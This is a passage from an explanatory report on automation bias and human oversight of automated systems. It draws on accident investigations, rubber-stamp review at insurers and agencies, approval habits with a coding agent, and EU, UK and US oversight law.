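The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting, an error that did not come from trusting the automation. At its usual setting of three metres, the alarm might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

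### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, one aircraft was classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. CNAS (2017), an American think tank, attributes the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

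The crews had few good ways to check these classifications. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal, but the system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other radars, and some were poorly connected even to their own battalion headquarters. The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft.

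The Army had designed the procedure for heavy missile attacks, in which trusting the software made more sense. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong.

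The crew's error was one of commission if it fired because of a wrong classification, and one of omission if it did not stop the software from firing automatically. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not establish which happened in each case. The board warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. It recommended giving operators more control, although this would do little for a crew that still could not tell an aircraft from a missile. It also recommended repairing the identification system and improving the information available to crews.

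A U.S. Army Research Laboratory team also studied the shootings and recommended re-examining both the automation and the expertise operators needed. The team called part of the problem "undisciplined automation" of Patriot's control functions, according to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal.

### Asiana flight 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing in clear weather at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft had been too high on its approach, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the autopilot was set to a higher altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power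 to maintain speed, into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed.

The word HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot, but none of the three pilots on the flight deck noticed the change. They could also see the airspeed and the runway lights that show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. At 500 feet the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Under the airline's procedures they should have abandoned the landing at that point. They became aware of the low speed and height at about 200 feet, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

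Failing to respond to the falling airspeed was an omission error. No aid had recommended the wrong autopilot mode, so choosing it was not a commission error in the sense used here.

The pilots had some reason to expect the autothrottle to protect them. Informa Markets explains that the autothrottle could "wake up" and add power at low speed even when disconnected, and that the captain had seen this in simulator training. It would not do so in HOLD mode. Neither Asiana's training nor Boeing's manuals mentioned this exception, and many of the Boeing 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know about it, according to HindSight (2014), an aviation safety magazine.

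Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the airspeed, but argued that they had reasonably believed the autothrottle would maintain it. KQED reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB listed the crew's inadequate monitoring among the probable causes and the poorly explained automation among the contributing factors. It attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload and fatigue as well as reliance on automation. In a separate letter, the NTSB (2014) recommended demonstrating to pilots when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed.

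Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand". According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, he also warned that designers trying to compensate for human unreliability had unintentionally created opportunities for new and possibly more serious errors. Skitka had raised the same concern about decision aids.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

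On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over if necessary.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each change erased the history it needed to predict her path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that, it was designed not to brake hard if braking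 could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it.

Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because it and Uber's self-driving system might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator had a clear view of the woman for the full 5.6 seconds, from about 350 feet away. A driver at 45 mph who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 0.7 g would need about 200 feet to stop. But the operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's control screen, but the car had recorded no interaction with it at that time. Her video service account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

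This was an omission error, since the car neither responded to the danger in time nor prompted the operator to respond. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

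### Tesla's Autopilot

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. He was using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The car left its lane, entered the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit, and accelerated towards the barrier. The driver had a game running on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. He had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. If so, he was not watching the road even though he knew Autopilot had failed there.

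The driver's failure to take over was another omission error. In 2020 the NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's lack of response, which it blamed on distraction and overreliance. It said Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement contributed to the crash. Tesla settled the family's lawsuit in 2024.

In another Autopilot crash, in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a driver reached for a dropped phone and his car killed a woman beside a parked vehicle. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that the driver was solely to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator.

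Unlike such a verdict, an NTSB investigation does not assign fault or liability. The agency explains this in its Tempe report and notes that federal law bars its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its distinction between a "probable cause" and a "contributing factor" is therefore not a ruling on who was more to blame.

### Is complacency an explanation or a label?

Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) and Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) argued that terms such as "complacency" are folk models, familiar labels that seem to explain an error without identifying how it happened. An investigator may say that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. Nothing could then prove the explanation wrong. Hindsight makes it more persuasive because the investigator, unlike the crew, knows which of many signals mattered.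 Blaming complacency can also direct attention to the crew's attitude and away from a hidden warning or a monitoring job that nobody could do well.

*Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2008) replies to these critics. It argues that the three concepts in its title are based on many experiments, that researchers can measure them separately from performance, and that evidence could refute claims about them. Research on complacency can meet the same standard. In the 1993 monitoring experiment, for example, changing only the pattern of the automation's reliability changed how many failures people caught.

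That answers the claim that complacency has no scientific basis, but not the objection to using it to explain a particular accident. An accident involves one crew and one outcome, so there is no comparison group as there is in an experiment. To show that automation made the Tempe operator inattentive, investigators would want to know how often she looked at her phone when she drove an ordinary car. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but people also use phones while driving cars with no automation.

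A fairer test of the objection is whether the people involved had a usable way to check the automation:

| Accident | Available check | Main obstacle | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty, loss of GPS | Loran-C and the letters on the receiver | Brief alarm, small display in another room | Omission |
| Royal Majesty, approach to land | Missing buoy and lookouts' reports | Convincing but wrong map | Commission |
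| Patriot | Identification signals and other radars | Poor equipment and weak links | Commission or omission |
| Asiana 214 | Airspeed display and runway lights | Workload, fatigue and a misunderstood mode | Omission |
| Tempe | View of the road | Phone use and long monitoring | Omission |
| Mountain View | View of the road | Phone use and weak driver monitoring | Omission |

The objection is most convincing for Patriot, because calling its crews complacent implies that closer attention would have revealed the error, and their equipment might not have given them the information they needed. It is least convincing for the last two hours before the Royal Majesty ran aground, when people on the bridge gave the second officer contrary evidence.

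Design mattered even in this grounding. *On Your Watch* examines the part automation played in it and how to make automated systems better "teamplayers". If the autopilot had compared GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed, the second officer might never have faced that evidence. That does not make his response to the lookouts reasonable.

The Tempe operator could easily have checked the road at any moment, but watching it for a whole shift was much harder. Uber's test cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls it surprising that the NTSB accepted the evidence that people monitor automated cars poorly and still named the operator's failure as the probable cause. This criticism supports changing the job, since another operator might also have stopped watching. But the evidence concerns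 people whose attention drifts while they try to monitor, so it does not excuse someone who streams a television programme.

### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

Accident reports can't show how often people miss automation failures, because calculating that rate requires both the number of failures they missed and the total number they could have caught. The reports include only some of the missed failures, since most do no damage, and almost none of the total. The Royal Majesty's officers had dealt with earlier GPS problems by switching the autopilot to another mode until the signal recovered. Nobody investigated those occasions, and they became known only because the ship later ran aground.

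Patriot's rate of friendly fire depends heavily on the denominator. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put it at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches two wrong engagements out of 11. Per coalition sortie, the rate was about one in 20,500, or two aircraft in about 41,000 sorties. Neither figure measures how often crews accepted a wrong classification, because that would require a count of all wrong classifications, including those crews rejected.

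The share of accidents to which a factor contributed does not by itself show how much that factor raises the risk of an accident. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine accidents in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35. If officers on 35 per cent of uneventful voyages knew equally little about their equipment, the figure would not show that poor knowledge made accidents more likely.

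Simulator studies avoid this problem because researchers plant every failure and can count the ones that people catch. Companies could also collect such evidence during routine work. Uber's test cars had cameras facing the operator, so managers could have reviewed a random sample of trips, including uneventful ones, and measured how often operators looked away from the road.

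## When human reviewers approve automated decisions without examining them

The Tempe operator had to notice a failure while the car kept moving. Many organisations give people a job that looks easier, in which an automated system proposes a decision and waits for their approval. For example, an insurer may have a doctor sign each refusal to pay a claim. This oversight fails if the reviewer rubber-stamps decisions, approving them without examining them. Overreliance is one cause of rubber-stamping, but an employer can also design the job so that a reviewer can do little else.

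### Four hundred cases a day

Suppose a reviewer has 400 cases a day and spends one minute on each. That takes six hours and 40 minutes, leaving 80 minutes of an eight-hour day for breaks and cases that need longer. If the system errs in 1 per cent of cases, only four of the 400 decisions are wrong.

Suppose she catches three of the four errors and mistakenly objects to 2 per cent of the 396 correct decisions. She will raise about 11 objections, eight of them unfounded. If each takes ten minutes to write up, she needs another 110 minutes and cannot finish in eight hours. Her manager will also see that most of her objections were wrong.

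If she approves everything instead, she finishes early and is right 99 per cent of the time. A manager who rechecks 30 of her decisions has about a 74 per cent chance of finding no errors. Disagreeing therefore takes time and may damage her reputation, while agreeing has no downside for her unless someone traces an error back to her. A smaller caseload would give her more time, but she would still have these reasons to agree.

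Careful review may not be worth the time either. In this example, the reviewer spends 510 minutes catching three errors, nearly three hours each, which is worthwhile only if an error does serious harm.

### What an approval rate can show

A reviewer who approves 99 per cent of decisions may seem to be rubber-stamping, but in this example a perfect reviewer would do the same:

| How the reviewer works | Errors caught, out of 4 | Approval rate |
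|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects four cases at random | almost always 0 | 99% |
| Catches half the errors and never objects wrongly | 2 | 99.5% |
| Catches every error and never objects wrongly | 4 | 99% |

To tell reviewers who examine decisions from those who approve them without looking, the organisation has to know which decisions were wrong. It could have someone else re-examine a random sample, or add cases with known errors to the queue. Records of which files a reviewer opened are less informative, because people can open a file without taking it in. But a reviewer who never opens the file cannot have checked the decision against it.

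### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. A program called PXDX compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the program marked the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

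At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At one minute each, they would take 5,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 15 people. Cigna had previously paid many of these claims because an ordinary review could cost more than the test. Each month it sent its doctors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. In Skitka's accountability experiment, holding students accountable for speed did not reduce their errors.

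The doctors were also unlikely to learn of their mistakes. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal. PBS News Hour reported that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of the more than 49 million denials that American insurers issued in 2021. One patient, himself a physician, appealed Cigna's refusal to cover a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal before an outside reviewer found that the test had been necessary.

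Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. ProPublica later reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about a fifth of refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. But those refusals were of a different kind and came from different plans, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

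Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that no one was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. A former executive disputed that the system was created to speed up payment, saying that Cigna had been paying these claims before it introduced the system. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna members later sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to review their claims thoroughly.

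### Poor review and no review

If ProPublica's account is correct, automation bias poorly describes what happened at Cigna. The process did not require doctors to open any files, so they were not overlooking evidence in them. Training or a lighter caseload might help doctors who miss errors even though they read the file, have time to think and can overturn the decision, but training can do little for doctors whose job is to sign refusals in batches. Legal tests of meaningful review depend on similar distinctions.

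Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, removed human review from much of the process. It compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their annual tax records to find overpayments. It often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half would therefore appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to owe money. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, but the scheme left recipients to prove the calculation wrong.

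In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on this averaging was not valid, and in 2020 it agreed to refund such debts. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm it caused.

### Officials who overrule an algorithm

Officials sometimes overrule an algorithm even when disagreeing takes more effort. Screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a program that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. If the program rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labels an investigation "mandatory", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

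A software fault caused the program to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how screeners responded to errors. Screeners sent 66 per cent of all cases with the "mandatory" label for investigation, and 57 per cent of those that had the label by mistake. They therefore rejected 43 per cent of the mistaken labels. (A mistaken label means only that the program miscalculated the score, so some of these children may have needed an investigation anyway.)

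Screeners were better at recognising scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate nearly 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Their judgment seems to have been sound, since after investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

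The screeners had advantages that Cigna's doctors lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, which still contained correct information when the program's data were wrong. They had also learned the job before the county introduced the program, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Agreeing with the program could also lead to an unnecessary investigation that took staff away from another child. The county investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after it introduced the program, probably because it had no capacity for more.

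Officials may also follow an algorithm selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. None found evidence that they do. In the second, the experiment on teachers' contracts from Romeo and Conti's review, participants favoured advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This selective adherence did not reappear among the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, which took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits. The scandal may have made them more careful.

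A large study for the European Commission found that people can pass on an algorithm's discrimination even if they seldom follow its advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "generic" AI, which favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers warned participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

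Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they did not follow either very often. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight*, an earlier conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, reports that participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the grades were two points apart. The AI still changed the outcome. Participants without an AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. A low rate of agreement with an AI therefore does not prove that human oversight is effective.

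Participants had a financial reason to follow both AIs. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. In later interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs code on a user's behalf. By default, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The company's article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them.

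The 93 per cent approval rate does not by itself show fatigue, because attentive users would approve the same share if 93 per cent of the requests were for harmless and useful actions. A better test would be whether people approve a larger share of harmful requests late in a long session than at the start.

Users can also switch on automatic approval, which stops the requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had changed how they oversaw the agent, letting it work and stepping in when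 something went wrong, and had not necessarily given up oversight.

That is plausible, but more interruptions do not show that users check as much as before. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but once they switch on automatic approval, they have to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users examined less of the agent's work. Many interruptions were not safety checks either. In a sample that Claude itself classified, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

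The heaviest users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, rather than changing their behaviour as they gained experience. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Approving each action an AI agent takes is not always safer than reviewing its work at the end. Someone who skims 100 approval requests may catch fewer mistakes than someone who lets the agent finish and then examines the result. But a review at the end is too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

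### Code review when output doubles

Software companies usually have a colleague review code before the developer merges it into the main program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes. The monthly average rose from 21.2 changes per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

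| Share of proposed changes | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

In early 2025, about 11% of changes had no human review. By April 2026, there were about 3.1 times as many changes and about 32% had no human review, so the number of unreviewed changes had grown about ninefold.

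The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and the share that developers merged fell only slightly. Less human review may still have done harm, because the merge rate is an outcome of the review process and cannot show whether that process caught the errors. Reversals are better evidence, but they happen only after someone notices a fault. He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and do not rule out other harms.

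Approval without comment also does not prove that a reviewer was careless, since she may have read the code and found nothing wrong. Reviewers do not seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. After the company set its target, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9 per cent more human comments than the same developers' other changes of similar size in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging.

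Studies of other projects differ on whether AI-written code gets less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 224 organisations and found that the share of changes reviewed by a person was typically about eight percentage points lower when developers had used AI. By June 2026, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46 per cent for other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most changes made jointly by people and AI without explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than changes written by people, although projects merged them faster. The extra comments could mean that reviewers were more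 careful or that the code had more problems.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to track the code that people no longer examine.

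## Laws that require human oversight

Software companies can mostly decide how much code a person should review, but the law requires human oversight for some other decisions. A person must be able to review, correct or stop what an automated system decides. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on this. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, it is probably the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names.

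### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Others help make decisions in areas listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, education, credit and asylum. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

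Article 14 mainly concerns providers. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
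- remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely, for example with a button.

The second item requires only that providers make awareness possible. A provider might argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough, even if overseers accept as many wrong outputs as before. In Skitka's training experiment, a short lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so even an overseer who knows about the bias may miss what the system fails to report.

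The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member did not reduce errors. Two reviewers may also do little better than one, because the same resemblance may mislead both. Separate checks should at least stop each person from leaving the work to the other. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

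The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no limit on caseloads. An employer could therefore give a well-qualified reviewer 400 cases a day, unless a regulator decided that she lacked the necessary support.

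Deployers and providers do not have to comply with these rules yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the Act's 2026 amendment. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the annex and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also weakened a more general duty to educate staff who operate AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, organisations previously had to ensure that these staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to support their learning.

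### Automated decisions under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to.

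Under guidelines that European data protection regulators finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. Human involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna refused insurance claims in batches without opening the files. In the EU, this would probably not count as meaningful involvement. The standard is harder to apply to a reviewer who opens each file, spends a minute on it and nearly always agrees with the computer.

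The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores to predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

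The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, adds that the court interpreted Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people are protected without having to invoke it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, describes two reasons for the ruling. First, the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Second, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people could lose their right to an explanation of the score, because the bank usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

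This test depends on how strongly the score influences the outcome, so nobody has to prove that bank staff were careless. That makes it easier to apply than a test of automation bias, but it can also cover careful lenders. If low scores predict unpaid debts well, a loan officer who examines every application may still refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the ruling that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR. Training the loan officer and warning her about automation bias would not change how much the loan depends on the score.

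Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that European regulators had set out in guidelines. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The government can also make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

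But failing the test has weaker consequences under the British law. Organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation therefore has less reason to stage a token review, because it can admit that a decision is automated and provide the safeguards. The safeguards help only people who use them, and few of the patients whose claims Cigna refused were expected to appeal.

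### Medical software in the United States

Since 2016, American law has excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, one of which is that it enables professionals to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them. If software fails any of the criteria, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device. Programs that analyse medical images always fail a different criterion, so the mammogram software in the earlier experiments would count as a device.

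The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains how the agency applies these criteria. It warns that automation bias can cause commission and omission errors, and that the bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the independent-review criterion.

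For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from ordinary clinical information. It would still oversee a program that predicts whether a patient will have one in the next 24 hours. National Law Review points out that many situations in health care could count as time-critical.

To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should include a notice of any missing or unexpected information about the patient. Developers should put the most useful details first to avoid overloading the user, and some may need to run usability tests.

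In January 2026, the FDA changed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the 2022 version required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. The new version allows a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, and it discusses automation bias under the criterion on independent review instead of the one on recommendations. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the FDA to make such changes without first seeking public comment. The FDA issued the revision on 6 January and replaced it with another version on 29 January.

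Experiments gave the earlier rule some support, because wrong advice tended to do more harm when an aid recommended an action than when it only organised information. But a list of options doesn't help a doctor if the software has added implausible ones just to meet a legal requirement.

Cooley criticises the FDA for basing its concern about automation bias on a single 2004 paper, published before smartphones were common. The paper's age matters little, because later experiments also found that wrong advice misled doctors and medical students. The claim about urgency is less well supported, because experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results.

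People also don't always check advice when the decision isn't urgent. The FDA lists alerts about dangerous drug interactions among the functions that can be exempt if they meet the independent-review criterion. In Lyell's prescribing experiment, medical students could check such alerts in a drug reference, but they still followed nearly two-thirds of the false ones. The criterion is whether the software lets professionals review its advice, not how often they do or whether they catch its errors.

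### The case against oversight duties

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people often cannot. In his view, the policies fail to protect people and also do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch the errors.

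Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Before the algorithm affected anyone, the agency would therefore need to have evidence that people can catch its errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the AI Act makes providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, even though deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and training. They argue that courts could interpret the deployer's duty to provide competent and supported overseers as covering automation bias, though that provision doesn't mention it.

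They also warn that providers may encourage overseers to overcorrect. If an AI is usually right, a strongly worded warning could lead an overseer to reject additional outputs that are mostly correct. The people affected by those decisions may then be worse off, even though the overseer is less prone to automation bias.

Another objection concerns the exemption from the high-risk rules. A provider can claim it for a system in a listed area if the provider's own assessment concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But if the reviewer defers to the system, it may influence the decision anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before they claim the exemption.

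### The case for them

The AI Act requires providers to design systems that people can understand and stop, and it requires deployers to choose competent overseers and give them authority. Regulators can fine organisations that breach these duties. An employer may blame an overseer for a mistake, but it would still have a duty to provide the necessary support.

Such conditions seem to affect how well people oversee a program. Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners, who could check the program against other information, rejected many of its mistaken labels, while Cigna's doctors reportedly signed refusals without opening the files. But the two jobs were too different for this comparison to prove that better conditions caused better oversight.

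The Act also treats oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy. It does not allow a provider to sell an inaccurate system on the grounds that someone will correct its errors.

Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how regulators interpret the word "effectively" in Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it requires measures that reduce automation bias in practice, so a warning that didn't work would not be enough. On that interpretation, the Act would meet part of Green's demand for evidence. If regulators accept a warning and a named overseer as sufficient, his criticism would apply almost unchanged. His criticism also remains strong where people can't recognise the system's errors even with plenty of time and authority, because they wouldn't know when to press the stop button.

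### What evidence a regulator could demand

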